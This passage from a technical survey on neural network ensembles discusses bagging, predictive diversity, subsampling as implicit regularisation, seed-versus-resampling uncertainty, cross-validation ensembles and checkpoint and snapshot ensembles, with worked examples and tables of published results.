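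That suggests letting each member see more distinct examples. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, tested the common explanation that bootstrapping hurts because each member sees fewer unique examples. Even after they adjusted for this, bootstrap ensembles of deep networks gave no benefit over simpler baselines. Their tests covered small ensembles on tasks with little label noise, so results could differ on noisier problems.

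The two results are compatible. Missing data can explain why bagging does worse than varying the seed. Restoring that data can close the gap without putting bagging ahead, because different seeds already supply the differences that resampling would add. For this reason, Nixon and colleagues question whether resampling is a useful source of uncertainty at all. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) argues, however, that varying only the seed misses the uncertainty that comes from limited data.

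### Why forcing diversity harms large networks

Bagging is one of many methods that make members more diverse but less accurate, and the others tend to fail on large networks too. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained 574 ensembles of three or four networks on image datasets, adding a term to the loss that either rewarded the members for predicting differently or penalised them for it. Varying the strength of this term let them control diversity without removing any data.

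The effect of rewarding or penalising diversity depended on the size of the networks. Rewarding diversity improved accuracy in 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, it lowered accuracy in 61% and made no significant difference in another 29%. Penalising diversity hurt 56% of the small-network ensembles, but 74% of the large-network ensembles did as well as before or better. On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18s reached 71.5% accuracy, and the strongest reward for diversity reduced that to 70.2%.

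Because a probability cannot exceed 1, two networks that are already confident in the correct label can differ much only if one becomes less sure. Suppose two large networks both give the correct label a probability of 0.98. If one drops to 0.68, the average falls to 0.83 and the ensemble's loss rises from 0.02 to 0.19. Two small networks that both give the correct label 0.5 can move to 0.8 and 0.2 without changing the average. Diversity doesn't hurt the ensemble in this case, and it may help on an image that both networks get wrong.

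Large networks are confident and correct on most images, so training that adds diversity must do so mostly by changing good predictions. Abe and colleagues checked this by finding the test images on which the reward had increased diversity most. An ordinary ensemble would already have labelled most of them correctly. The same was true of small networks, but they make many more uncertain predictions, which disagreement can improve.

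Two further experiments support this account. Large networks benefited from added diversity when they were trained to predict an unbounded number, a task where one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Added diversity also harmed large classifiers less when they were trained with label smoothing, which changes the loss to discourage very confident predictions.

Abe and colleagues did not test bagging in these experiments, so the explanation applies to it only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable, since a member that never saw some of the training images will be less confident on similar images that other members classify correctly. The explanation also helps make sense of the results of Kim and colleagues, where language models that were worse individually made a better ensemble. The next word in a text is rarely certain, so members can often differ without spoiling confident,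 correct predictions.

Combining networks of different designs that are about equally good is a gentler way to get diversity. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,400 such ensembles of four from 31 designs for CIFAR-10 and 92 for ImageNet. At a given level of member performance, mixed ensembles did slightly better than ensembles of a single design. But the best ensembles consisted of the best individual networks, which made nearly the same predictions. Among random forests, by contrast, the most diverse forest was also the best.

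The switch between the two patterns seems to happen around the size at which a model can fit its training data perfectly. In simple classifiers of handwritten digits, larger members first improved the ensemble by becoming more diverse. Past that size, they kept improving it by becoming more accurate, while diversity fell.

### Subsampling as a penalty on large weights

The clearest theory of what subsampling does comes from linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of features. Ridge regression adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This pulls the weights towards zero and makes the fit less sensitive to noise, much as weight decay does in a neural network.

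LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk (2019), in *The Implicit Regularization of Ordinary Least Squares Ensembles*, analysed a large ensemble of regressions with no penalty at all. Each member sees a random subset of the examples and a random subset of the features, and it gives a weight of zero to every feature it doesn't see. Averaging therefore shrinks the weights. If α is the share of features each member sees, γ the ratio of features to examples and σ² the variance of the noise, and the signal has variance 1, the error beyond the unavoidable noise is

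((1 − α)² + σ²α²γ) / (1 − α²γ)

For example, with half as many features as examples (γ = 0.5) and as much noise as signal (σ² = 1), the error is 1 if every member trains on all the features, no better than always predicting zero. If each member trains on about 59% of them, the error is 0.41, the lowest possible under the formula. LeJeune and colleagues proved that, for random Gaussian features and weights and a dataset that grows without limit, this minimum always equals the error of ridge regression with the best possible penalty.

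The formula does not depend on the share of examples each member is trained on. As long as every member has more examples than features, subsampling the examples does not change the error of a very large ensemble, and it raises the error of a small one. With one feature for every five examples and σ² = 1, a single regression on all the data has an error of 0.25. A regression on a random 63% of the examples has an error of 0.47, and an average of five of those has 0.29. Adding members brings the error of the average closer to 0.25 but never below it. So for this stable learner, an ensemble trained on subsampled examples can at best match a single regression on all the data, which agrees with Breiman's rule.

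Later papers, including *Generalized equivalences between subsampling and ridge regularization* (2023) and *Precise Asymptotics of Bagging Regularized M-estimators* (2024), study regressions that already have a ridge penalty. A very large ensemble of ridge regressions on subsampled examples has the same error as one ridge regression on all the data with an equal or stronger penalty. Smaller subsamples correspond to a stronger penalty. Subsampling therefore helps if the original penalty was too weak, but not if it was already the best one. The equivalence is specific to ridge regression and fails for the lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to zero.

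Neural networks are not linear, so this doesn't prove anything about them. It does suggest one reason why bagging disappoints on standard image benchmarks, where researchers have already spent years tuning weight decay and other penalties. A network that overfits badly for lack of tuning might gain more from bagging.

### Where subsampling may still help

Subsampling is most likely to help learners that are unstable but have no randomness of their own, such as trees, and models too small to be confident about most inputs. Lee and colleagues add shallow models and models whose loss has a single minimum, because random starting weights hardly make them differ. For these, it may be worth losing a third of the data to get any diversity at all, though the linear theory shows that diversity alone does not guarantee a gain.

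Resampling changes a small training set more than a large one, so the members should differ more, but each lost example also matters more. A recent medical study shows that this extra difference is easy to mistake for an improvement. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (Hariharan, Gowda and Anala, 2026) uses records of 2,039 people, 70% of them for training, to predict how a patient's diagnosis, test scores and brain measurements will develop over five years. Its encoder compresses a patient's history into 64 numbers, from which a second network generates forecasts.

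Hariharan and colleagues compared four ways of making five such systems differ and scored each by its "encoder diversity gain" over a single model. Different seeds scored 0.042, a penalty on similar encoders 0.041, randomly hiding input features 0.035, and bootstrap samples 0.082. They chose bootstrap samples because these scored almost twice as high as seeds, the next best method.

The score is based on cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The bootstrap encoders averaged −0.041. Hariharan and colleagues read this as a sign that the encoders actively diverge, but a value this close to zero is about what one would expect from any two networks trained from separate starting weights, since nothing forces them to store the same information in the same positions.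 Two encoders can also have a similarity near zero and still lead to identical forecasts.

The study does not show that the larger gain improved the predictions. Hariharan and colleagues report accuracy only as averages over single models with different seeds, and never compare the accuracy of the four kinds of ensemble. Bootstrap members did produce the largest share of epistemic uncertainty for two of the three measurements, but that share is computed from the spread between members, so it rises with any added disagreement, whether or not the disagreement improves predictions. The methods section also describes an ensemble whose members differ only in their seeds, which conflicts with the later choice of bootstrap samples. Testing a bootstrap ensemble and a seed ensemble on the same patients would show whether the extra diversity made up for the lost data.

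## Do random seeds capture the uncertainty that comes from limited data?

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on 900 photographs of skin lesions. A different set of 900 photographs would have given a somewhat different classifier, so some of the uncertainty about each prediction comes from having only these 900. A deep ensemble does not measure this uncertainty directly, because its members all train on the same photographs.

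Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka (2026) make the same point in *Generative Models and Statistical Validation*, a review for physicists. They add that resampling the data would capture this uncertainty, but that an ensemble of networks that share one design does not reliably reveal that the design is wrong.

Yet deep ensembles give useful uncertainty estimates. Even *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles*, which criticises them for missing the effect of limited data, calls them the state of the art. Jain and Bates (2025) offer an explanation in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*. In their measurements, the randomness of training contributed more to epistemic uncertainty than the choice of data did.

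### Splitting uncertainty into a seed part and a resampling part

Jain and Bates start from the Bayesian form of mutual information, which averages over all plausible settings of the weights instead of over the members of an ensemble. It measures how much knowing the right weights would reduce the doubt about the label. With two classes and a large dataset, it is approximately

variance of the predicted probability / (2p(1 − p))

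where p is the true probability of one class. The formula comes from treating the entropy curve near p as a parabola. Deviations above and below the average cancel, which leaves their variance times half the curvature. If the predictions vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, the mutual information is about 0.005 when p is 0.5 and about 0.026 when p is 0.95. The same spread counts for five times as much when the outcome is nearly certain, because more data could then remove most of the doubt.

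Averaging over all plausible weights of a large network is infeasible, so Jain and Bates use the bootstrap. They train networks on many resampled versions of the data and compute the mutual information of the resulting predictions. They prove that the ratio of this estimate to the Bayesian quantity approaches 1 as the dataset grows, under conditions that neural networks may not meet. An ordinary bootstrap sample leaves out some examples, but most of their experiments keep every example and give each one a random positive weight in the loss, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The theorem covers both methods.

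If several seeds train on each resample, the estimate splits exactly into two parts:

- seed part = the mutual information among the seeds of one resample, averaged over the resamples
- resampling part = the entropy of the overall average prediction, minus the average entropy of the resamples' own average predictions

For example, suppose we train four networks, using two resamples with two seeds each, and every network predicts the probability that a lesion is malignant. Entropies again use natural logarithms.

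| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.509 |
| Resample B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.587 |

The mutual information among the seeds is 0.102 for resample A and 0.086 for resample B, so the seed part is their average, 0.094. The overall average prediction, 0.65, has entropy 0.6474. The averages for the two resamples, 0.7 and 0.6, have a mean entropy of 0.6419, so the resampling part is the difference, 0.0055. The two parts sum to 0.0995, which equals the mutual information of all four predictions computed at once.

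A deep ensemble's mutual information has the same form as the seed part, except that every network trains on the original data. So a deep ensemble measures roughly the seed part, but not the resampling part.

### How large each part is

Jain and Bates trained 25 networks on the original data for each task, then 25 networks on each of 25 resamples, which makes 650 networks. For ImageNet they used 10 and 10 × 10 to save computation. The four tasks were:

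- CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer ResNet trained from scratch
- ImageNet, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, with the same design
- AG News, 120,000 news articles in four categories, with a small pretrained language model that they trained further on the task
- 900 photographs of skin lesions, benign or malignant, with a small two-layer network on top of fixed features from a pretrained image model

They then plotted the resampling part against the seed part for all test points and fitted a straight line through the origin. A slope of 0.11 means that the resampling part is typically about 11% as large as the seed part.

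| Task | Slope of resampling part on seed part | Slope minus the share due to few seeds | Rank correlation of deep ensemble with seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| AG News | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| Skin lesions | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The seed part was larger on every task. Deep ensembles gave estimates 84% to 98% as large as the seed part and ranked the test points in nearly the same order. That ranking matters for uses such as sending the most doubtful cases to a doctor. However, the correlations compare a deep ensemble with the seed part alone, not with the total. They show that a deep ensemble measures the seed part well, which is unsurprising because the two differ only in whether the data are reweighted.

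The third column of the table corrects for the small number of seeds. The average of 25 networks still contains seed noise, so the averages for two resamples would differ slightly even if the resampling had no effect. In the example above, the two-seed averages differ by 0.1, which could easily be chance because seeds within a resample differ by 0.4.

The size of this effect can be estimated by treating each part as a variance, as the approximate formula allows. Let V be the true variance between seeds, D the true variance between resamples, and S the number of seeds, which is also the number of resamples. The measured resampling variance is (1 − 1/S)(D + V/S), because averaging S seeds leaves V/S of their noise. The measured seed variance is (1 − 1/S)V. Dividing the first by the second gives D/V + 1/S, so the reported slope is too high by 1/S, or about 0.04 with 25 seeds and 0.10 with ten.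 Correcting for this makes the resampling part smaller relative to the seed part, which strengthens the finding.

Other design choices make the resampling part look smaller. Reweighting may have too little effect on networks that can fit nearly every training example whatever its weight. When Jain and Bates used ordinary bootstrap samples, which omit some examples, the slope rose from 0.11 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.37 to 0.47 on AG News, but fell from 0.66 to 0.61 on the skin lesions. Even an ordinary bootstrap sample contains only examples from the original dataset, while a new dataset would contain new ones.

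How much the resampling part matters may depend more on the type of training than on the number of examples. The skin-lesion result seems to fit the idea that it matters most when data are scarce, but when Jain and Bates cut CIFAR-10 to 5% of its images, or 2,500, the slope rose only to 0.21. The two tasks that start from a pretrained model have the highest slopes, probably because the seeds control less of the final network. On the skin lesions, the seeds affect only a small network on top of fixed features.

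### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem assumes that the model is well-specified, meaning that some setting of its weights gives the true probabilities, and identifiable, meaning that only one setting does. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions are doubtful for neural networks.

Neural networks are not identifiable, meaning that different weights can produce the same function. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, analyses how this happens in networks with one hidden layer. For example, a neuron that computes max(x, 0) with an input weight and an output weight of 1 can be replaced by two neurons whose weights all equal √0.5, each computing half of the function. The sum of squared weights is 2 in both cases, so weight decay does not favour either version. A network with a spare neuron can divide the work in infinitely many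 such ways, which cannot be distinguished with any amount of data.

This breaks the theorem's proof, which relies on the plausible weights narrowing to a single point as data accumulate. It might matter less if the data determined the function, because mutual information depends only on the predictions. Rügamer shows that the variance of the predictions then goes to zero even though the weights stay uncertain. But real seed ensembles don't meet that condition. Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 networks disagreed on over 10% of test images, so they had learned different functions, not just different weights for the same function.

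A more serious problem is that the theorem's conditions force the seed part of the uncertainty to be small. The proof assumes that training finds essentially the best weights for each resample, and that these are unique. Two seeds trained on the same resample would then produce nearly the same network, and almost all the uncertainty would come from resampling. Jain and Bates illustrate the theorem with logistic regression, where the bootstrap agrees very closely with the Bayesian answer. But the loss in logistic regression has a single minimum, so the seed part is zero, and a deep ensemble of logistic regressions would show no epistemic uncertainty.

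The theorem applies where resampling the data accounts for all the variation between models, while deep ensembles work where seeds account for most of it. Jain and Bates measured a larger contribution from seeds than from resampling on four tasks, but this doesn't show that the total variation is close to the Bayesian quantity for these networks, or therefore that deep ensembles approximate that quantity.

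### The case that seed ensembles are incomplete

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that the common methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete. They list five sources of it:

- Data uncertainty: another training set would have given another model.
- Procedural uncertainty: another seed would have given another model.
- Approximation error: the type of model cannot represent the truth.
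- Estimation bias: training on limited data, with penalties such as weight decay, pulls the average model away from the best one available.
- Distributional uncertainty: the model meets inputs from a different source than its training data.

They argue that deep ensembles capture only procedural uncertainty. To test this, they drew 20 separate datasets from a known one-dimensional function with added noise and trained ten networks on each. The variance of all 200 predictions estimates data and procedural uncertainty together. With 100 training points, it averaged 0.041, while the variance within a deep ensemble of ten networks was 0.007. With 500 points, the figures were 0.013 and 0.004.

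These gaps are much larger than the results of Jain and Bates would suggest, and the set-up may explain part of them. The networks in the comparison trained for 500 epochs, but the deep ensemble for 100 points seems to have trained for only 250. The standard deviation of the ensemble's estimates was also larger than their mean. In the same experiment, seeds caused more variance than data at almost every input, so a well-matched deep ensemble should have captured more than half of the total.

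In a test on real data, Jiménez and colleagues divided 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate subsets of about 12,000 and trained five networks on each to predict the logarithm of the trip's duration. Unlike bootstrap samples, these subsets share no examples. From their figures, the average variance is 0.0129, of which seeds account for 0.0096 and data for 0.0033. A deep ensemble trained on one subset's worth of data gave a variance of 0.0083, about 64% of the total.

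Here the data part is about a third as large as the seed part, within the range Jain and Bates found. With only five seeds per subset, more than half of it could be leftover seed noise, unless the analysis corrected for that. So the two papers largely agree on the measurements, but Jain and Bates stress that seeds capture the larger part, while Jiménez and colleagues stress what seeds miss.

Adding resampling did not correct the estimate. On the taxi data, a bootstrapped ensemble gave 0.0082, almost the same as the seed ensemble. Jiménez and colleagues note that a bootstrap can only draw on examples already in the dataset and is only approximate for small samples.

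Their argument about bias is harder to answer, because bias shifts all members' predictions together and so doesn't appear in the disagreement between them. When a network predicts both a value and the noise around it, its noise estimate also includes its bias. If the true noise variance is 0.01 and the prediction is off by 0.5, the network tends to learn a noise variance of 0.01 + 0.5² = 0.26.

Defenders of deep ensembles can reply that many uses need only a ranking of inputs, and that an incomplete measure of uncertainty is good enough for this if the missing part is high for the same inputs. Jiménez and colleagues provide some support, since uncertainty from limited data and uncertainty from the training procedure were strongly correlated in their synthetic experiment. They recommend treating ensemble estimates as lower bounds on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove, rather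 than abandoning them.

Neither paper tests whether adding the missing part would make an estimate more useful. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) notes that mutual information and the variance of predictions both estimate regret, the extra error a model makes compared with the best possible predictor, and proposes scoring such measures by how well they identify it. By this standard, an estimate that includes resampling would be better only if it identified high-regret inputs more reliably than an estimate from seeds alone.

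### Why seed disagreement is higher where data are scarce

There may be a reason the two parts are correlated. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, give a formula for extremely wide networks trained on the whole dataset at every step. Such a network behaves almost like a linear model, and training changes its prediction at an input only to the extent that the input resembles the training examples.

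With a single training example x₁ labelled y, and ignoring the small penalty on the weights, the formula reduces to

trained prediction at x = s(x) + k(x)(y − s(x₁))

Here s is the function the network computes before training, which depends on the seed. The similarity k(x) is 1 at x₁ and 0 at inputs that have nothing in common with it.

At the training input x₁, the starting prediction cancels out, so every seed predicts y. Far from x₁, the similarity k is 0 and each network keeps its starting prediction, so the seeds disagree as much as they did before training. At an input where k is 0.5, the variance between seeds is 75% of its starting value if the starting predictions at that input and at x₁ have correlation 0.5. The seeds therefore disagree most where training data are missing, even though every network trained on the same data.

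In the same formula, the label y enters every network's prediction in the same way. If y is wrong by 1, every prediction shifts by 1 at x₁ and by 0.5 at the input with similarity 0.5, so the disagreement between networks does not change. Seed disagreement in this model therefore depends on how close the training examples are to the input, but not on whether their labels are reliable.

Real networks have finite width, and small differences between them grow during training in ways this formula leaves out. The formula is still a plausible explanation for why seed ensembles can indicate where more data would help.

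### The uncertainty of the average

Users of an ensemble usually rely on its average prediction, but the spread between members describes how far a single member tends to be from that average. The two differ because averaging removes seed noise. By the earlier formula for correlated members, an ensemble of M networks has variance

D + V/M

where D, earlier written ρs², is the variance that comes from the data, and V, earlier (1 − ρ)s², is the variance between seeds.

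Jain and Bates's suggestion that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data holds only for small ensembles. By the corrected slopes in the table above, the remaining seed part falls below the data part at about 14 members on CIFAR-10, five on ImageNet, three on AG News and two on the skin lesions. More data also reduces both parts, as it did when Jiménez and colleagues went from 100 to 500 points in their synthetic experiment.

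The formula also suggests another reason why deep ensembles do well. Using the spread V as the uncertainty of the average counts the seed noise in full, although averaging has removed most of it. With five members, V is at least as large as D + V/5 whenever the data part D is no more than 80% of the seed part V, as it was on all four of Jain and Bates's tasks. The overstated seed noise then makes up for the missing data part. But these two errors in the size of the estimate offset each other by luck, and they might not on a task where limited data matter more.

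*Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* describes a way to estimate the two parts separately, for networks that predict a number and the noise around it:

1. Train an ordinary deep ensemble, and save a copy of each member shortly before the end of training.
2. For each member, replace the training labels with simulated ones, drawn from that member's own predicted values and noise.
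3. Repeat the last stretch of training from the saved copy, using the simulated labels.
4. Use the average squared difference between each member and its retrained copy as the data part, and the variance between the original members, divided by M, as the seed part.

Starting from the saved copy keeps the retrained network close to the original, so the difference between them comes mostly from the labels and not from a new random path through training. The original members are unchanged, so the ensemble loses no accuracy. If the repeated stretch is a fifth of training, it adds a fifth to the computation. The paper reports significantly better confidence intervals than ordinary deep ensembles give. However, the method adds the two parts as if they were independent, and Huang and colleagues note that the parts are not.

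Huang and colleagues take the opposite approach and remove the seed part. They train a second network from the same starting weights, but with every label set to the average output of an untrained network, which is zero. In the one-example formula, this network predicts s(x) − k(x)s(x₁). Subtracting this from the first network's prediction leaves k(x)y, which doesn't depend on the starting function. Two networks can therefore replace an infinitely large ensemble, and repeating the procedure on different parts of the data gives confidence intervals from as few as four training runs. The guarantee holds only for extremely wide networks.

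### Cross-validation ensembles

Many ensembles in medical imaging vary the training data because researchers often use nnU-Net, a program that sets up and trains networks for segmentation (marking which parts of an image belong to an organ or tumour). By default, nnU-Net runs five-fold cross-validation, in which each of five networks leaves out a different fifth of the data, and averages their predictions on new images. Researchers often treat disagreement between these networks as epistemic uncertainty.

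Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Folds*, checked 14 segmentation studies from 2020 to 2025 that used ensembles to estimate uncertainty. Seven claimed to use a deep ensemble but actually used a cross-validation ensemble. Three correctly described their cross-validation ensembles, three used real deep ensembles, and one trained its members with different loss functions.

Kirscher and colleagues then compared the two kinds of ensemble, using five members and the same settings for each. Every network in the deep ensemble trained on all the training data, while every network in the cross-validation ensemble trained on 80% of it. The images were pelvic MRI scans (GoldAtlas), abdominal CT scans (CURVAS) and photographs of the retina (RIGA), and several experts had marked each one. All figures in the table are multiplied by 100.

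| Measure | Ensemble | GoldAtlas | CURVAS | RIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with expert consensus (higher is better) | Cross-validation | 84.6 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| | Deep ensemble | 85.2 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | Cross-validation | 19.3 | 19.6 | 19.9 |
| | Deep ensemble | 16.7 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Failure detection (lower is better) | Cross-validation | 9.7 | 4.6 | 5.7 |
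| | Deep ensemble | 9.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Match with expert disagreement (higher is better) | Cross-validation | 54.4 | 50.3 | 73.7 |
| | Deep ensemble | 54.5 | 49.2 | 72.9 |

Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. A model that is 90% confident about some pixels and right about 70% of them has a gap of 20 percentage points on those pixels. The deep ensemble had a lower calibration error on all three datasets, and each difference was statistically significant.

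This result is hard to interpret because members of the deep ensemble saw a quarter more examples than members of the cross-validation ensemble, and the extra data alone could improve their calibration. A deep ensemble trained on 80% of the data would have separated the effect of seeing fewer examples from the effect of seeing different ones. The comparison is still useful because someone choosing between the two methods in practice faces the same difference in data.

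Kirscher and colleagues' evidence on failure detection is weaker than their summary suggests. They ranked images by how much the ensemble members' segmentations differed, then measured the average error on the remaining images as they set aside those with the most disagreement. The deep ensemble did better by 0.2 to 0.4 points, but they mark none of these differences as significant. The score also improves when the segmentations are more accurate. On GoldAtlas, the deep ensemble's overlap with the consensus was 0.6 points higher, which could account for the entire 0.4-point gain.

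Similar failure detection is expected if most of the disagreement in both ensembles comes from seeds. Cross-validation captures only part of the data uncertainty because any two members share most of their examples. For example, the average of n measurements with variance σ² has variance σ²/n across datasets. If one leaves out each fifth of the measurements in turn and averages the rest, the five results have an expected variance of only σ²/(4n). By this calculation, a five-fold ensemble would show about a quarter of the variance that comes from limited data. If the full data variance is a third of the seed variance, as it was for the taxi trips, cross-validation would add only about 8% to the variance between members.

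Kirscher and colleagues recommend cross-validation ensembles only for showing where experts disagree. On CURVAS and RIGA, these ensembles' uncertainty maps matched the variation between experts better by about one point, and both differences were significant. On GoldAtlas there was no difference. They suggest that training on different data partly imitates expert disagreement. But experts who disagree about a blurred edge would mostly still disagree if the model had more training images, so their disagreement is closer to noise than to epistemic uncertainty. A better match with the experts therefore does not mean that cross-validation ensembles are better at measuring the effect of limited data.

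## How does one training run yield several models?

Deep ensembles, bagging and cross-validation all need one training run per member. A single run, however, passes through thousands of weight settings, and saving a few of them as checkpoints takes only disk space. But checkpoints from one run tend to be either too similar or too inaccurate to be worth averaging.

### Averaging the last few checkpoints

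The simplest method is to train a network as usual, keep several of its later checkpoints and average their predictions. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (*Checkpoint Ensembles*, 2017) tested this by keeping up to 15 checkpoints with the best scores on held-out data. With small networks on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy by about 2.1 points over the single best checkpoint, while averaging five networks with different starting weights raised it by about 4.3 points. On news articles sorted into 46 topics, the gains were about 1.2 and 2.0 points. So the checkpoints gave half or slightly more of the gain from separate training. These figures are averages over many learning rates, some too high for stable training, so a well-tuned network may gain less.

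Another option is to average the checkpoints' weights instead of their predictions. This produces a single network, so prediction takes no more computation than usual, but there are no longer several models whose predictions can differ. Averaging can help when a run keeps overshooting the minimum. If a network has a single weight w and a loss of w², such a run might leave checkpoints at w = 1 and w = −1, each with a loss of 1. Their average is w = 0, where the loss is zero. If the loss rises between the two checkpoints, however, the average may have a higher loss than either, as probably happened when Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of separately trained language models.

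*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting beyond Continual Learning* (2022) notes that checkpoints too far apart may not lie in the same part of weight space, in which case averaging their weights fails. Checkpoints too close together are nearly copies. *Training Tips for the Transformer Model* (2018) found hourly checkpoints slightly better than ten-minute ones for a translation model. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) tested seven tasks, from image classification to speech recognition, and got the best results by averaging over about the last 1% of training. The averaged networks reached a target score in 78% of the usual number of steps, but their final scores were only slightly better.

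Developers of large language models use weight averaging. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the released base model is a weighted average of the last six checkpoints, which were saved just 25 steps apart, and it was better than any of the six.

Even neighbouring checkpoints of a language model can give different answers. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tracked the benchmark scores of models with up to 13 billion parameters. The scores rose overall but fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next, and the answers to many individual questions kept flipping between right and wrong. Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints steadied the scores, as did taking a majority vote among their answers.

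Both methods also raised many of the scores a little. For the largest model, weight averaging raised the overall score from 0.477 to about 0.483. Nishida and colleagues' theoretical argument does not predict this rise, because they treat the score as changing linearly between nearby checkpoints, in which case averaging the weights can only smooth the scores. The rise probably comes from curvature, as in the example with w².

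*Revisiting Checkpoint Averaging for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) notes that averaging predictions usually helps more than averaging weights where both are possible. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, averaging weights lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

### Why ordinary checkpoints make a weak ensemble

In *Snapshot Ensembles*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2017) examined how useful checkpoints from an ordinary training run are in an ensemble. They trained image classifiers for 300 epochs and saved six evenly spaced checkpoints. The learning rate was 0.1 for the first half of training, 0.01 for the next quarter and 0.001 for the last quarter.

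The first three checkpoints, at epochs 50, 100 and 150, had much higher error than the final network. At a high learning rate, each step is too large for the weights to settle into a minimum, and the error drops sharply only once the rate falls. The last three checkpoints were accurate, but their predictions were highly correlated. With gradients of equal size, 50 epochs at a rate of 0.001 move the weights only about as far as half an epoch at 0.1, so the checkpoints at epochs 250 and 300 had little chance to differ from each other.

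### The snapshot method

A snapshot ensemble avoids both problems by lowering the learning rate many times in one run instead of once. Huang and colleagues set the rate at step t with a formula they took from earlier work by Loshchilov and Hutter:

α(t) = (α₀ / 2) × (cos(π × mod(t − 1, ⌈T/M⌉) / ⌈T/M⌉) + 1)

Here T is the total number of steps, M is the number of cycles, and α₀ is the highest learning rate. Each cycle lasts ⌈T/M⌉ steps, which is T/M rounded up to a whole number, and the mod term is the number of steps since the current cycle began. The cosine falls from 1 at the start of a cycle to almost −1 at the end, so the learning rate falls from α₀ to nearly zero.

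The full procedure is:

1. Start from random weights and choose T, M and α₀.
2. At each step, set the learning rate from the formula and update the weights as usual.
3. At the end of each cycle, when the rate is close to zero, save a copy of the weights. This is a snapshot.
4. Carry on from the same weights. The formula returns the rate to α₀, and the next cycle begins.
5. After M cycles, average the predicted probabilities of the last m snapshots.

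The low learning rate at the end of a cycle lets the network settle into a region of low loss, so each snapshot is accurate. The high rate at the start of the next cycle moves the weights far enough out of that region that the next snapshot is different. The method depends on Loshchilov and Hutter's observation that a much shorter schedule reduces accuracy only slightly. If a network needed all 300 epochs to become good, the early snapshots would be useless.

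Suppose training lasts 300 epochs, with six cycles and an initial learning rate of α₀ = 0.2. Each cycle is 50 epochs long, which is about 39,000 steps for CIFAR's 50,000 images in batches of 64. Within each cycle, the learning rate falls as follows.

| Epochs since the cycle began | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.181 |
| 20 | 0.131 |
| 25 | 0.100 |
| 30 | 0.069 |
| 40 | 0.019 |
| 49 | 0.0002 |

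The learning rate stays high for nearly half the cycle and then drops quickly. The run saves snapshots at epochs 50, 100, 150, 200, 250 and 300, and the rate jumps back to 0.2 after each one except the last. Huang and colleagues always use the latest snapshots because they have had the most training and tend to have the lowest error. An ensemble of three would therefore use those from epochs 200, 250 and 300. Adding the second and third snapshots gave the largest improvements.

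### Other ways to spend the same training time

Training a snapshot ensemble takes as long as training one network, so a fair comparison gives other methods the same number of epochs. Huang and colleagues made this comparison on CIFAR-100 with DenseNet-100, a 100-layer image classifier, and trained every method for 300 epochs in total.

| How the 300 epochs were used | Test error |
|---|---|
| One network, ordinary schedule | 19.25% |
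| One network with dropout | 18.77% |
| Six checkpoints from an ordinary schedule | 19.30% |
| Six runs of 50 epochs, each from new random weights | 18.38% |
| Six snapshots, α₀ = 0.1 | 18.12% |
| Six snapshots, α₀ = 0.2 | 17.41% |

Averaging six ordinary checkpoints was no better than using one network, so the improvement from snapshots comes from the cycles rather than the number of models. Continuing from the old weights also helped. On CIFAR-10, snapshots reached an error of 3.44%, compared with 3.74% for one fully trained network and 4.52% for the six short runs. The short runs were probably more diverse, because each started afresh, but 50 epochs are too few to train a network this large from scratch.

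On smaller networks, which need less time to train, the short runs came closer to the snapshots. With DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-100, the short runs had an error of 22.51%, against 21.93% for snapshots with α₀ = 0.2 and 23.34% for snapshots with α₀ = 0.1.

In the paper's main table, snapshots with α₀ = 0.2 beat an ordinary single network on all 14 combinations of network and dataset. They also beat snapshots with α₀ = 0.1 on ten of the 14, presumably because the bigger jump between cycles adds diversity. Huang and colleagues give no error bars, and since they report test errors for both values of α₀, quoting only the better one makes the method look slightly better than it is.

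The exception was a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with α₀ = 0.1, where the snapshot ensemble had an error of 5.73%, compared with 5.52% for a single network. Raising α₀ to 0.2 reduced the ensemble's error to 5.32%. One would expect the least benefit on CIFAR-10, because two accurate networks are likely to give the same answer when there are only ten classes. Huang and colleagues found the largest gains on datasets with 100 or 200 classes.

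### How many cycles?

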